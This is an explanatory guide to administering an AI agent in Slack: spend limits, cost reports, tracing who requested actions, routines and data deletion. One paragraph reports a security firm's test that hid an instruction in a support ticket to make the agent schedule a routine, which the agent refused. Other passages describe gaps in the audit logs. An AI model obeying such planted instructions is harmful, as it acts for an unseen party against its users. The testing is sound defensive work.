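Suppose Claude is halfway through fixing the order loader for Tomas when #data-eng reaches $300. Claude stops and tells him in the thread that he has reached a Claude Tag spend limit, which an Owner can raise. The wording is the same for a channel limit and an organization limit, so he can't tell from the message which one he has hit. He can find out by checking whether Claude still works in #analytics.

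Tomas can ask for more usage without leaving Slack. His administrator's notification shows whether a limit or the available balance caused the block. If Ines raises the #data-eng limit to $400, the work doesn't restart by itself, so Tomas has to tag Claude again in the same thread. The new limit also resets the warnings. The first is now set at $300, which the channel has already spent, so another warning should appear almost at once.

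Tomas probably won't have to explain the task again. Anthropic says that after a company runs out of usage credits and buys more, a retry continues with the thread's conversation and context. It doesn't say this about spend limits, but the instructions for retrying are the same. Files that exist only in the sandbox may be gone by the time Ines responds. On a long task near the end of the budget, Tomas should therefore ask Claude to upload code to GitHub and post drafts in the thread as it works.

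Several other problems can stop Claude in a similar way, and raising the Claude Tag limit doesn't fix them.

| What stopped Claude | What to do |
| :--- | :--- |
| A Claude Tag spend limit | An Owner raises it, or the member waits for the next month |
| Not enough usage credit | An administrator enables or buys credits |
| The organization's extra usage limit | An Owner raises it in the general usage settings, or the member waits for the next usage period |
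| A rate limit | The member waits, usually for a few seconds, and sends the message again |

The extra usage limit is easy to miss because Ines sets it on a different page. If Pellworth reaches that limit, Claude can stop working in the channels even though Claude Tag has used only $600 of its own $1,000 limit.

Rate limits control how fast Claude accepts work, and a request that hits one costs nothing. Pellworth could hit one on the first day of the month if many people start threads at once. A different rate limit can interrupt a task in progress. Claude usually then retries automatically, after about two minutes the first time, and makes up to three attempts. If an organization often hits either limit, Anthropic recommends spreading out heavy use or contacting its account team.

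### Finding out where the money went

The simplest report shows spending by channel. Anthropic suggests giving each team its own channels if a company wants to charge costs back to departments, so that the channel report also works as a team report. At Pellworth, the team totals would be only roughly accurate. Ruth is an analyst, but the cost of her warehouse query counts toward #data-eng because she asked it there.

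Analytics also divides channel spending by the kind of work:

- **Engaged** work happens in threads where someone tagged Claude, replied to it or asked it for a reminder.
- **Proactive** work is anything Claude started on its own before someone addressed it.
- **Scheduled** work comes from recurring tasks, or routines.

A fourth category, Monitoring, covers the free reading. The percentages are approximate, and the page updates once a day.

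This report is more useful than the channel report for deciding what to change. If Scheduled accounts for 40% of the $1,000, Pellworth's routines cost about $400 a month at list price, and Ines can ask each team whether anyone still reads the results. If the Proactive share is high, she can turn off automatic replies in the channels where they help least. If the Engaged share is high, employees are asking for the work, so to reduce that spending she would have to ask them to use Claude less or choose a cheaper model for routine requests.

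Neither report shows how much each person spent. Enterprise customers can get that from the Analytics API, which lets a program retrieve usage data. Only the organization's primary owner can create the necessary key, so Ines may need that person's help. The results list Slack user IDs instead of names.

The report assigns the cost of each reply to the person whose message Claude was answering. If Tomas asks Claude to investigate a failed load and Ruth asks a follow-up question in the same thread, Tomas might be assigned $6 for the investigation and Ruth $2 for the answer to her question. According to Anthropic, the cost of a routine goes to whoever set it up, even if the whole channel uses the results. If Claude starts work on its own, the cost usually goes to the person whose message it acted on, or failing that, to whoever brought Claude into the thread or started the thread. Tomas could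 therefore appear to be a heavy user because he set up a popular routine, or because Claude often acts on his messages without being asked.

Some spending isn't assigned to any person, such as the cost of work Claude starts by itself in a thread that another app began. These costs appear in a row without a user ID, so the amounts assigned to people can add up to less than the total.

Companies that built this report earlier in the year should check it, because the September version of Anthropic's *Attribute costs to users* used an older report in its example. Anthropic now warns that the older report keeps only the 100 largest entries for each period and doesn't indicate when it has left any out. If 130 people used Claude on one day, a daily report by user would be missing 30 of them. The Claude Tag figures also left out one-to-one DMs in September. They now include those DMs, even the ones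 billed to members' seats, so the figures can include usage that Pellworth's Claude Tag limit never covered.

Another older report, described in Anthropic's *Get Per-User Cost*, is even less suitable because it leaves out Claude Tag's work in channels. Ruth's and Tomas's requests in #data-eng wouldn't appear in it.

### What Ines can't cap

Ines can't limit how much one person spends in channels. If Tomas asks for twelve long investigations that cost $20 each, he uses $240 of the $300 for #data-eng, and everyone else there shares the remaining $60. Ines can see this in the per-user report only afterwards. Tomas could do this by accident, because members don't see a price before they ask for something.

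The role switch wouldn't help, because it would block Tomas everywhere. Ines could move his large tasks to a new channel with its own limit. That would protect the others in #data-eng as long as he remembered to use the new channel, but nothing would stop him from running large tasks in #data-eng again.

A channel limit doesn't stop people from spending in other channels, either. When #data-eng reaches $300, Ruth can ask her warehouse questions in #analytics, where Claude has the same access to the warehouse and Ines has set no channel limit. Questions about the loader's code are harder to move, because Claude can't access the repositories from #analytics. A default limit would restrict how much spending Ruth could shift to #analytics. But it would apply separately to each channel and group DM, so people could still spread their requests across several of them until they reached the organization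 limit.

The $300 limit on #data-eng doesn't guarantee that the channel can spend $300. If #analytics spent $800 in the first two weeks, #data-eng could use at most the remaining $200, even if it had spent nothing so far. To protect the full $300, Ines would have to keep all other usage within $700, for example by limiting each of the seven other channels to $100. A new channel, a group DM or employees using the DM trial could still push other usage past $700, because they draw on the same $1,000 organization limit.

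If Ines lets Claude answer in a channel shared with the valve supplier, Pellworth will presumably also pay for requests from the supplier's staff, because the organization that set Claude up pays for its work in channels. She should set a low spending limit for that channel before turning Claude on there.

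## Finding out who asked for an action

The per-user cost report can show Ines who has been using Claude, but not what they asked for. Suppose that on Friday, December 4, she opens one of the two data repositories on GitHub and finds a new issue (GitHub's term for a bug report or task). It describes a bug that makes the order loader skip orders without a delivery date, and it proposes a fix. The author is the Claude GitHub App, and an engineer has already started on the fix. Ines wants to know who requested the issue.

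She can't start with the list of people who have access to the repository, as she normally could, because anyone in #data-eng can have Claude create an issue. That includes Ruth, who can't open the repository to see the result.

Ines has five records to check:

| Record | What it can show about the issue | Who can read it | Plan |
| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| GitHub | When Claude created it, and possibly a link to the Slack thread | Anyone with access to the repository | Team and Enterprise |
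| The Slack thread | Who wrote to Claude and what they asked for | Anyone in the channel | Team and Enterprise |
| The Activity page | Whether a routine might have created it, and who set up that routine | Owners | Team and Enterprise |
| The network events export | Probably nothing, because GitHub traffic takes another route | Owners | Team and Enterprise, but only on request in July |
| The session transcript | The messages to Claude and the step that created the issue | Anyone with a suitable Compliance API key | Enterprise |

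### From the issue to the thread

Anthropic says each of Claude's commits and pull requests links back to the Slack thread it came from. It doesn't promise this for issues, so Ines may not find a link. GitHub's own log won't show who asked, either. Pluto Security notes that a connected service records the account that acted, which in a channel is normally Claude's. However, a task that uses a member's personal connectors appears under that member's name.

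Without a link, Ines can search Slack for messages from around the time Claude created the issue. She starts in #data-eng, the only channel where Claude can now reach the repository, and finds a thread that Tomas started on Monday to ask why a data load had failed. On Thursday, Ruth replied, "Can you write this up for the engineers?" and Claude created the issue.

A log with a single "requested by" column could easily have listed the wrong person. Tomas started the work, but Ruth asked for the write-up, and she may have expected a Slack message rather than a GitHub issue. The thread shows both requests in order and in their original wording.

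Ines can't always rely on finding such a thread. Slack's settings may let members edit or delete their messages. Her Owner role in the Claude organization also doesn't let her read private Slack channels. If Claude had created the issue before she corrected its access in #legal, the request could be in a thread there that she can't open, and she would have to ask one of the lawyers. Tomas could also have made the request in a direct message, where Claude can use repositories connected to his own account.

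### The log Anthropic promised

Anthropic wrote in its launch post that administrators could view "a log of everything that @Claude has done", including who requested each task. Its current documentation contradicts this: "There is no per-action log of every task and who asked." The July version, *Review what Claude Tag has done*, already contained that sentence, so the contradiction appeared within weeks of the launch.

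Anthropic's other launch material was less clear about what the log would contain. A help article from around the launch said that an Audit view listed "every scheduled and one-time task" and all network calls made under Claude's identity. "One-time task" could mean any request or only a routine that runs once. A day after the launch, Zweben's article said that Anthropic recorded every routine, memory write and network call made with Claude's credentials, but it didn't mention a record of who had asked.

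The Activity page, which Anthropic called the Audit page in July, is the closest match to Zweben's description. It has tabs for scheduled work, memory and network events. Only Owners can open it now, although Admins could too in July. An ordinary request like Ruth's doesn't get its own entry on any of the tabs.

### A missing entry in the network export

Network events is the most promising tab for finding out who asked for a task that Claude has already finished. Ines chooses an hour, in UTC, and downloads a file of the requests Claude sent through Agent Proxy. If a person prompted a request, its entry names the Slack user and links to the thread. In July, the tab appeared only if a company had asked its Anthropic account team to turn on the export, so if Ines can't see it, she should ask that team.

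The export probably won't show who asked for a GitHub issue. In July, Pluto had Claude create one under the GitHub App's identity, but found no entry for it in the export for that hour or the hours around it.

Pluto tested only one issue, but the result matched Anthropic's documentation. According to the download panel, the export left out Git traffic and requests through MCP, the standard that some connectors use. Pluto writes in its summary that such actions "leave no trace", which is true of the export but not of the company's records as a whole, since GitHub listed Claude's app as the issue's author. Pluto recommends relying on each connected service's own log.

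Ines should assume that the export still leaves out GitHub activity, since Claude's GitHub requests still go through a separate proxy. Anthropic now also calls the export "best effort" and warns that a request can go through without an entry, so the export may also miss traffic it normally covers. An entry for a warehouse query is good evidence that Claude contacted the warehouse, but a missing entry doesn't show that it didn't. To rule out contact, Anthropic tells administrators to check the warehouse's own log and, on Enterprise, the session transcript.

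### Reading the transcript

The transcript is the fullest record of what happened. According to Anthropic's *Retrieve session transcripts*, it contains the messages people sent, Claude's replies, and Claude's tool calls and their results. Ines could find Ruth's message and the call that created the issue. She could also read the session if the thread were in #legal, because the API covers the whole organization and Anthropic lists no exception for private channels.

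Pellworth's primary owner has to turn on the Compliance API before anyone can use it to retrieve Claude Tag's transcripts, according to Anthropic's *Compliance API FAQ*. The primary owner can then create a key for reading transcripts, and an organization owner can create one for that organization only. The October version of the FAQ said that the API's cloud transcripts covered only Cowork, another Anthropic product, so a company that checked then may not realize that it can now retrieve Claude Tag's transcripts too.

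With a key, Ines or a colleague in IT would go through these steps:

1. Request a list of cloud sessions from the right period and pick out the ones marked as Claude Tag.
2. Retrieve their transcripts and look for the call that created the issue.
3. Read the messages before that call and note the sender's user ID.
4. Match the ID to a name in the organization's list of users.

In the first step, Ines could easily make the mistake of using the API to filter sessions by Ruth's user ID. The filter matches the session's owner, and an agent owns any session that someone starts by mentioning Claude in Slack. Ines would get none of those sessions, however often Ruth had written to Claude, and could wrongly conclude that Ruth hadn't asked for anything.

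The other mistake is to search only Thursday, the day Claude created the issue. The API filters sessions by when they began, and this one began on Monday with Tomas's question. It can't filter by latest activity, so she has to search back to the start of the thread.

The record has separate fields for the person who started a session and the sender of each message. Here the first should identify Tomas and the second Ruth. Either field can be empty, because Anthropic fills it in only when it can identify someone. A request from an automated workflow is one likely reason for an empty field. Claude can now answer such requests in most channels, though in Pluto's July tests it ignored messages posted by apps.

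The transcript leaves out images and Claude's reasoning. Ines can see that Ruth asked for a write-up and that Claude then created an issue, but not why Claude chose GitHub over a message in the thread. The API also cuts off each tool input at 10,000 bytes by default. If the issue is very long, she should request the higher limit of about a megabyte.

An Enterprise company could collect every transcript and build something close to the log in the launch post, with gaps wherever the sender was unknown. It would have to collect the transcripts before they were deleted, because the API can't return them afterward.

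The same API has an Activity Feed, which records events such as sign-ins and changes to settings. It wouldn't identify Ruth, because it contains no prompts or replies, but it could help Pellworth find out who gave Claude access to the system it used. If a channel manager added a repository to #data-eng, for example, the feed would show that this person had changed the channel's repositories. It wouldn't show which repository they added, because for changes on that settings page it records the fields but not their values. The feed keeps six years of activity but nothing from before the company first enabled the API, so Pellworth should enable it before it needs to investigate anything.

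### When a routine does the asking

Now suppose Ines finds another issue that Claude created at 7 a.m. on Thursday, before anyone had written in #data-eng. In October, Tomas had asked Claude to check the overnight load every weekday at 7 and open an issue if it had failed. His request set up a routine, so Claude opened Thursday's issue without a new request.

Routines can also watch channels for a topic or follow a pull request until it merges. According to Anthropic's *Set up routines*, they use the channel's access with the same permissions as a typed request. Claude therefore doesn't need Tomas's own accounts to run his 7 a.m. routine, and the routine can't reach anything he couldn't reach by asking in the channel. The time of an action is only a rough clue to which routine caused it, because Claude may guess the time zone if whoever set up the routine didn't name one.

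Anyone in the channel can create a routine. In Pluto's July test, one member set up a daily job with a plain-language request, without any confirmation or approval. Claude scheduled it and replied that it was live and that any channel member could change or pause it.

Requiring approval for routines would do little to limit Claude's access, since any member can already ask for the same task by hand every morning. The risk is that a routine keeps acting and spending money after people have stopped reading its posts, whereas someone who types a request usually looks at the result. Approval would make more sense for routines that change something in another system than for a daily summary in Slack.

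Pluto also checked whether someone outside the conversation could create a routine. It hid an instruction in a support ticket telling Claude to set one up, then asked Claude to summarize the ticket. Claude wrote the summary, refused the instruction and said that the person should ask directly if they wanted a routine. As with Claude's other refusals, Pellworth can't count on Claude refusing every time.

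### Who set the routine up, and who changed it

The Scheduled work tab on the Activity page lists every routine in the organization. Pluto reported that the tab showed a routine's schedule and prompt but not its creator. The test routine also left no entry in the network export, because it posted to Slack through MCP. The testers had to use the original Slack thread to trace the routine to a person.

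"View details" for a routine now includes a "Created by" name, so Ines can see that Tomas created the 7 a.m. routine. Anthropic's July documentation already described this field, which means either the company added it soon after Pluto's test or the testers didn't open the details.

The name may still be the wrong person's, because it identifies whoever set up the routine, and any channel member can edit the routine. If Tomas had asked only for a morning message and Ruth later told Claude to open an issue as well, the page would presumably still show Tomas. Ines would have to find Ruth's change in Slack or, on Enterprise, in a transcript. The transcript list has no field for a routine's name or schedule, so she would have to search by time and content.

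Members can check a channel's routines without an Owner's help. If Tomas types "@Claude !scheduled" in #data-eng, Claude lists that channel's routines. According to Anthropic, this command runs a fixed action, so Claude doesn't have to interpret it like an ordinary request. If Tomas names another channel he belongs to, Claude shows that channel's list only to him.

Under Anthropic's July instructions, Tomas's routine keeps running if he leaves the organization but stops if someone removes him from #data-eng. The instructions don't cover the case where Pellworth closes his Slack account when he leaves, which could count as both. The 7 a.m. check might continue with nobody responsible for it, or stop without the team noticing. Before he leaves, a colleague should check the routine and, if the team still needs it, set it up again under their own name.

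Anyone in the channel can stop a routine by asking Claude to disable it. In July, an Owner could also pause or delete it from the Scheduled work tab. Muting Claude with "@Claude !mute" affects only its replies in one thread, so routines can still post. Removing Claude from the channel doesn't delete its routines, and Anthropic says that adding Claude back restores them.

### Work that Claude starts by itself

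Unlike a routine, an automatic reply doesn't begin with someone's request. For example, Claude might investigate a bug that Tomas and a colleague have only been discussing.

If Ines then asks who requested the investigation, the accurate answer is that nobody did. She can still identify the messages that prompted it, but the latest one may not fully explain why Claude acted, because Claude also considers its memory and standing instructions. Claude uses the channel's access for this work, just as it would if someone had tagged it.

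The name on a reply is only a rough guide to whether someone asked for it. In the July version of Anthropic's *Control when Claude Tag responds*, "Claude" alone meant the reply came from its general presence in the channel, including replies nobody had asked for. "Claude" with a task in square brackets, such as "[debugging a failing deploy]", meant the reply came from a working session in a thread. But Claude can now also start a working session without being mentioned, so a task in brackets doesn't prove that a person requested the work.

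Members can stop these replies by turning off the "Respond automatically" setting, also called "How Claude participates". According to Anthropic, a channel manager can still change the setting when Ines has blocked other members from doing so. Members can also give Claude narrower directions, such as joining in only on questions about the loader. This may be unnecessary in a quiet channel, because after repeatedly finding that it has nothing to add, Claude stops following the conversation until someone mentions it again.

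### Channels Claude joins without an invitation

Ines may also find Claude in a public channel where nobody remembers inviting it. Anthropic gives several ways this can happen:

- A member opens a direct message with Claude and selects "Add to channel" on one of the channels it suggests.
- A member approves a message that Claude has drafted for a public channel it isn't in. Claude posts the message and joins.
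- The person who connected the workspace accepts one of Claude's weekly channel suggestions.
- Someone creates or renames a channel so that its name matches an Owner's auto-join pattern.

In all four cases, Slack's audit log shows that the Claude app joined but doesn't list an inviter. Ines can compare the channel's name with the auto-join patterns in her settings. If it matches one, Claude probably joined automatically. If Claude posted a message as it joined, a member probably approved a draft. Otherwise, someone must have selected one of the suggestions, and the log doesn't show who. Ines connected Pellworth's workspace, so the weekly suggestions go to her.

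### What a Team customer can reconstruct

If Pellworth were on the Team plan, Ines would have every record in the table except the transcript. She could still trace Ruth's issue through the Slack thread and the 7 a.m. issue through the routine's details. Pull requests would be even easier to trace, because each one links to its thread.

Warehouse queries are harder to trace. Suppose the BigQuery log shows that Claude's service account read a customer table on Tuesday at 3:10 p.m. Claude uses that account in both #data-eng and #analytics, so the log doesn't show which channel the request came from. The network export may have an entry that names the person and the thread. If it doesn't, Ines has to compare the time of the query with the threads in both channels. If Claude was working in several threads at that time, she may not be able to tell which one the query came from.

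She could make this easier by creating a separate service account for each channel, with the same read-only access. BigQuery's log would then at least identify the channel, but she would have more keys to manage.

Ines could also ask Claude in #data-eng which thread the query came from. She should use the answer only to find the thread, because Claude could pick the wrong session or describe it inaccurately.

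Without transcripts, a Team customer can't reliably recover the steps Claude didn't mention in Slack. If Claude read 20 files to answer Ruth and cited two, the thread wouldn't show the other 18. The network export might not show them either, since it left out Git traffic in July. If Ruth deleted her request, GitHub would still show the issue, but Ines might have no record of who had asked for it. According to Anthropic's *Compliance API*, an Owner can download a CSV file of organization events, but the file has no chat content. Anthropic doesn't say there which plans include the download.

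Ines can reduce the problem for future issues by adding an instruction to #data-eng: "End every GitHub issue with a link to this thread and the name of the person who asked for it." Claude might occasionally leave out the line or name the wrong person. But when the line is there, an engineer can go from the issue to the thread without asking an Owner.

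## Deleting a confidential conversation

The transcripts that help Ines trace a request also contain whatever people showed Claude. Suppose that on Tuesday, December 1, a lawyer pastes a draft contract from a possible new valve supplier into #legal, attaches the PDF and asks Claude to compare it with the old contract. The thread ends on Wednesday. On Friday, the supplier writes that the draft mistakenly included another customer's prices and asks Pellworth to destroy every copy.

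### Two copies of the draft

The lawyer can delete her message and the PDF from Slack, but Anthropic still has copies of both in the session transcript. According to Anthropic, changing or deleting a message or file in Slack does not remove a copy already in a transcript.

Editing the message could leave more behind than deleting it. In August, Anthropic said that Claude received each edit as a note and that the transcript kept both versions. If the lawyer had blanked out the prices, the transcript would still have contained them and would also have shown that she removed them. Deleting the message that starts a thread can close Claude's session, but the session goes into an archive with its full transcript.

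The draft may also be in more than one transcript. The lawyer's message went first to the channel's own session, which then opened the thread. Claude replaces a channel's session after about an hour of inactivity or about a day of use, and the old one goes into the archive too. If someone later asked Claude in #legal to look back at the comparison, the session that handled the request may also contain parts of the draft.

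Deleting Anthropic's copies doesn't delete the ones in Slack, either. The lawyer's message, the PDF and any replies in which Claude quoted the prices stay there until someone deletes them or Pellworth's Slack retention settings remove them.

### What Anthropic stores, and for how long

The table shows where details of the draft could be. The descriptions of the contents follow Anthropic's August documentation, and the periods are current.

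| What Anthropic stores | What it could contain from this conversation | How long it lasts |
| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Session transcripts | The pasted text, the PDF, what Claude looked up for the comparison, and its replies | Until someone deletes the channel's or workspace's data, or a retention period ends |
| Channel notes | Any price or date that Claude saved | Until someone deletes the notes or the data they belong to |
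| Routines | The instructions and run history of a reminder about the draft | Until someone deletes them, if they haven't ended |
| Account links | Nothing from the draft, only the link between the lawyer's Slack and Claude accounts | Until she disconnects her account or an Owner disconnects the workspace |
| Published web pages | A comparison that Claude published for the lawyers | As long as the company's retention rules for shared pages allow |

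Claude Tag transcripts have no default retention period, and the period a company sets for its ordinary Claude chats doesn't apply to them. Some administrators may expect a transcript to disappear after a month, because *How long do you store my organization's data?* says that Anthropic normally deletes API users' inputs and outputs within 30 days, but that rule is for developers who use the API.

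### What each action deletes

Ines has several options, but some that look like deletion don't remove anything. The effects on transcripts described below are current, but some details about notes, routines and published pages come from Anthropic's August tables and may have changed.

| Action | Transcripts | Claude's notes | Other effects |
| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Archive #legal in Slack | Stay | Stay | Claude stops responding there until someone unarchives the channel |
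| Remove Claude from #legal or turn it off there | Stay | Stay | Claude stops responding there |
| Delete the notes | Stay | Claude can no longer read them | Earlier versions stay in storage until someone deletes the channel's data |
| Remove the scope for #legal | Deleted, up to that moment | Deleted | The channel's routines and published pages go too, but its Slack messages stay |
| Delete #legal in Slack | Deleted | Deleted | The channel's routines and published pages go too, and the lawyers lose the channel |
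| Disconnect the workspace | Deleted for every channel and direct message | Deleted | Claude stops in every channel, but Slack messages and access bundles stay |
| Turn on the Enterprise retention setting | Deleted after at least 30 days without activity | Stay | The setting covers the whole organization |

According to Anthropic's Compliance API documentation, transcripts are deleted "when the channel is removed from Claude Tag". This presumably means removing the channel's scope, because typing "/remove @Claude" only takes Claude out of the channel.

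Uninstalling the Slack app from Pellworth's workspace would delete the same data as disconnecting it. However, some large companies install the app once for all their workspaces through Slack's Enterprise Grid. Uninstalling it there deletes nothing, so an Owner has to disconnect the grid in the Claude settings to delete the data.

### Getting the draft out of #legal

No control deletes the transcript of a single thread. To delete the draft herself, Ines has to delete everything Claude has recorded in #legal, including its work on unrelated contracts. Otherwise, she can ask Anthropic, which tells customers to contact their account team or its privacy address about requests the controls don't cover.

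Removing the scope is the best of her own options, because the lawyers keep their channel. The order matters:

1. Ines saves any other transcripts and notes from #legal that Pellworth has to keep.
2. She removes Claude from the channel, so that it doesn't start a new session while she works.
3. The lawyer deletes her message and the PDF from Slack, and Ines has someone delete any of Claude's replies that quote the draft. If they stayed, Claude could read them when it came back, and they would end up in a new transcript.
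4. Ines opens the #legal settings page and selects "Remove this scope". If the menu doesn't list that option, she would have to delete the channel in Slack or contact Anthropic.
5. She attaches "contracts-read" to #legal again and invites Claude back. Otherwise, Claude returns with only the access it inherits.

The lawyers then have to set up their routines again and tell Claude about any conventions it should remember.

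Ines should also ask whether the lawyer used her own connectors during the comparison. A task that uses them has a separate session that only the lawyer can open. The Enterprise retention setting covers these sessions, but Ines shouldn't assume that removing the scope does.

Removing the scope also helps if Pellworth needs to show the supplier what it did. According to Anthropic, the organization's audit log records the removal, and Enterprise customers can read the log through the Compliance API. The log doesn't record when someone deletes a channel in Slack or when the retention setting deletes sessions.

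Pellworth still couldn't tell the supplier when the last copy would be gone. Deletion begins at once and finishes in the background, but copies can then remain in Anthropic's routine backups for "a limited period" of unspecified length. Some data could be kept longer. Anthropic's *API and data retention* says the company may keep material for up to two years if its safety systems flag a session, and may keep data where the law requires it. Those rules are for the API, so Ines should ask whether similar ones apply to Claude Tag before Pellworth promises complete deletion.

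### Waiting for the retention setting

On the Enterprise plan, Ines can set Claude Tag to delete sessions automatically after a period of inactivity she chooses, from 30 days to 36,500 days (about a century). Claude Tag had no automatic deletion in August, so a company that checked then may not know about the setting.

If Ines chooses 30 days, the thread's session becomes due for deletion on January 1, since its last activity was on December 2. Deletion can take up to 30 more days, so the transcript may last until January 31. A new message, reaction or edit that reaches Claude restarts the initial 30 days, but merely reading the thread in Slack does not. If a colleague replies in the thread on December 11, the due date moves to January 10.

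The setting doesn't remove Claude's notes or published pages. If Claude saved one of the prices in a note, that price would still be there after the transcript was gone.

The setting also applies to the whole organization, and Ines can't exempt a channel or a person. If she chose a 30-day period because of #legal, it would also delete the sessions of Tomas's old engineering threads, along with transcripts she might need to trace a request. Nobody gets a warning or can recover a deleted session. If the lawyers had to preserve records for a lawsuit, Ines would need to export the relevant transcripts before turning the setting on.

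The setting suits a company that wants to limit how much old material it keeps. It is a poor way to meet the supplier's request, because it works slowly and deletes far more than the draft.

A few sessions can stay past the period, such as early-access sessions and coding sessions that Claude started on a member's own account from a direct message. If #legal ran in a self-hosted environment, the setting would delete Anthropic's copy of the transcript but could leave a local transcript and the PDF on Pellworth's machines. Pellworth would have to delete those files itself or configure the machines to remove most of them when each session ends.

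### Why a direct message would be harder to delete

At launch, Wu recommended direct messages for very sensitive material. If the lawyer had followed that advice, fewer colleagues could have seen the draft, but Ines would have had more trouble deleting it.

Like a channel thread, a direct message has a transcript and notes, but it has no scope of its own that Ines can remove. The transcript is deleted when someone disconnects the workspace or uninstalls the app from it, when the company's whole Claude organization is deleted, or when the transcript's retention period ends. According to Anthropic, the transcript remains if the lawyer disconnects her account in Slack, or even if she deletes her Claude account. The Team plan has no retention setting, so to delete one conversation Ines would have to disconnect all of Pellworth or ask Anthropic to delete that conversation.

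The retention setting also doesn't cover a one-to-one direct message session if the member had connected Claude through a personal plan or another organization when the session began.

For a confidential deal, the lawyers would do better to create a private channel with only the people who need to be there. Ines could attach "contracts-read" to it and remove the channel's scope when the deal ended. A channel is the smallest unit whose transcripts she can delete on demand, so it makes sense to keep material she may have to delete in its own channel.

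### Exports and other people's messages

Pellworth's ordinary data export leaves out Claude Tag's transcripts and notes, so Ines needs another way to save them before she deletes anything. On the Enterprise plan, she can retrieve transcripts through the Compliance API. Anthropic's *Design your compliance integration* advises companies that must keep these transcripts to export them to their own archive as they go.

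That archive would contain a third copy of the supplier's draft. None of Anthropic's controls can remove it, so Pellworth needs its own way to find and delete one conversation there.

The API can permanently delete ordinary Claude chats, but it can't delete Claude Tag transcripts at Anthropic. A security program that automatically deletes confidential material from chats could therefore find a confidential draft in a Claude Tag transcript but not delete it, so a person would have to deal with it. The program may also miss a contract that exists only as scanned pages, because the API returns only text.

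Some of the stored messages may come from people outside Pellworth. If Ines let Claude work in a channel with a guest from the supplier, the guest's messages would become part of the transcript, and Anthropic would hold them as Pellworth's data. The guest couldn't remove them from the transcript by deleting them from Slack. Pellworth would have to handle any request to erase them, but it would have no control for deleting one person's messages from a transcript.

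### Zero data retention, encryption keys and health data

Companies can't use Claude Tag with zero data retention, even to protect a confidential contract, because under that arrangement Anthropic doesn't store prompts or replies after it returns a response. Choosing another model in #legal wouldn't lift this restriction.

Under Anthropic's August rules, when a company switched to zero data retention, Claude stopped responding in Slack, but everything already stored remained until an Owner disconnected the workspace.

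Claude Tag is also unavailable to companies that manage their own encryption keys for data Anthropic stores. With some other Claude products, a company can make transcripts unreadable by revoking its key, but Pellworth can't do that with the supplier's draft.

Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) describes a plan that may eventually help. It would keep data in cloud storage that the customer controls, while still detecting misuse. The September announcement said the rollout would begin in the fall. Its list of supported products includes Claude Code and Claude Enterprise but doesn't name Claude Tag, so Pellworth shouldn't rely on the plan for Slack until Anthropic confirms that it covers Claude Tag.

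Under the US health privacy law HIPAA, a company that handles patient records needs a contract called a business associate agreement with a supplier that processes them. Anthropic's agreement doesn't cover Claude Tag. Claude Tag is also unavailable once a company applies the HIPAA configuration, an extra setting that extends the agreement to Claude Code and Cowork when they run on employees' computers. A company that has accepted the agreement without applying this configuration should still keep patient records out of Claude Tag.

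It is less clear whether a company can choose the region where Anthropic stores its Claude Tag data. Anthropic's API documentation describes a data residency option, but developers set it in requests from their own software, so it doesn't help someone typing in Slack. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, customers in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK contract with Anthropic Ireland, but that doesn't establish where their data is stored. A company that has to keep data in a particular country should get a written answer about Claude Tag before it connects Slack.

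### Whether Anthropic may train on the draft

Anthropic's commercial terms include the clause "Anthropic may not train models on Customer Content from Services," according to ConductAtlas, a service that keeps dated copies of companies' terms. The terms cover Anthropic's API and any other offering that refers to them, so they should prevent Anthropic from training on both the pasted draft and Claude's comparison.

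ConductAtlas captured that version in May 2026, before Claude Tag came out, so Pellworth should check that its own agreement contains the same clause. Anthropic words the promise slightly differently for its API, saying it never trains on retained data without the customer's "express permission". Ines should also check whether anyone at Pellworth has given such permission, for example by joining a data-sharing program.

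The ban on training doesn't shorten storage. Anthropic can comply with it fully and still have the supplier's prices in a transcript for years.

### Whether Pellworth could leave

Disconnecting the workspace would delete the draft, but it would also delete what Claude had recorded about Pellworth's work. In *Up the Stack* (July 2026), Princeton University computer scientist Arvind Narayanan and visiting fellow Akash Kapur warned that this kind of loss could make Claude Tag very hard to give up.

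Narayanan and Kapur argue that competition should push the price of using a model down toward the cost of running it, because the leading models perform similarly and customers can easily switch between them. AI companies therefore have a reason to sell products that are harder to replace. A "digital worker" embedded in every team gathers knowledge that nobody has written down elsewhere, and other work comes to depend on it. Narayanan and Kapur suggest that Claude Tag may be the first major release designed to work this way. They write that it becomes "a digital employee that effectively cannot be fired" unless someone builds in portability.

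Pellworth can take some of its data elsewhere. As an Owner, Ines can open and copy Claude's notes, which might take her an afternoon with only eight channels. On Enterprise, she can also retrieve the transcripts. The Slack threads, the code on GitHub and the contracts in Google Drive stay where they are.

The notes are readable but would be hard to move. They aren't in the data export, and copying them by hand would be a large job for a company with 2,000 channels. Pellworth would also have to rebuild its routines and connectors for another supplier's product, and its employees would have to learn to use it. The new product might not make good use of Claude's notes.

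Narayanan and Kapur published their essay less than three weeks after the launch, so it is a forecast rather than a finding about Claude Tag's customers. They acknowledge that this kind of dependence may not last. Companies keep much of their important data in other suppliers' systems, and open standards could make AI agents easier to replace. Pellworth, for example, keeps its contracts and sales data in Google's services, where Claude reads them. The warning is therefore more convincing about routines and working habits than about the notes.

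Pellworth can reduce the risk by keeping important knowledge in its own documents. Anthropic recommends putting longer instructions in a repository that Claude can read, and another product could read the same repository.

If Ines decided to leave, she would have to copy the notes and transcripts before disconnecting the workspace, which would delete them. Letting the subscription lapse wouldn't delete anything. In August, Anthropic warned that reconnecting the workspace within a few minutes could cancel the deletion. Access bundles stayed after a workspace was disconnected, so Ines should delete those separately and close Claude's accounts in Pellworth's other systems.
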